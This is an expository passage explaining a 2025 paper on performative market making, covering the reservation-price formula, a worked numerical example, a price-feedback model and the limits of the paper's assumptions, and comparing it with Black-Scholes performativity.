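Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, put performativity into an equation. Market makers are traders who constantly offer both to buy and to sell a share, and earn the difference between the two prices. If they have bought too many shares, they risk a loss when the price falls. A widely used formula therefore tells them to center their offers on a "reservation price":

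r = s − γqσ²(T − t)

Here s is the market price, q is the number of shares the trader holds, γ is the trader's risk aversion, σ is the volatility and T − t is the time left to trade. If s = 100, γ = 0.1, q = 5, σ = 2 and T − t = 1, the reservation price is 100 − 0.1 × 5 × 2² × 1 = 98.

The formula assumes that the market price moves at random, whatever the market makers do. Kleitsikas and colleagues drop this assumption. If one market maker is very large, or many use the same formula, the market price itself may follow their valuation:

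change in s = (r − εs) × time passed + random noise

where ε governs how strongly the price responds. With ε = 1, the price in the example would drift down at a rate of 2 per unit of time, because r is 2 below s. The price would then be moving towards what the market makers' model says the share is worth to them.

Kleitsikas and colleagues assume that ε is greater than 1. This adds a pull towards zero even when market makers hold no shares, so the equation makes sense only if zero stands for some normal price. They also assume that prices follow the model and don't measure whether they do. The paper therefore shows what would follow from performativity in this kind of trading, but isn't evidence that performativity occurs.

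The market makers' use of their valuation formula is partly self-defeating. It makes the market price conform to their valuation, as in Barnesian performativity, but it also gives the price a predictable drift, which the formula rules out. A trader who notices the drift can sell before the price falls. In the researchers' simulations, a market maker who did this earned more on average, and with less variation, than one who followed the standard formula. When options traders profited by removing departures from the Black-Scholes formula, their trades made it more accurate. Here, traders would profit at the expense of those still using the formula, giving those users a reason to abandon it.
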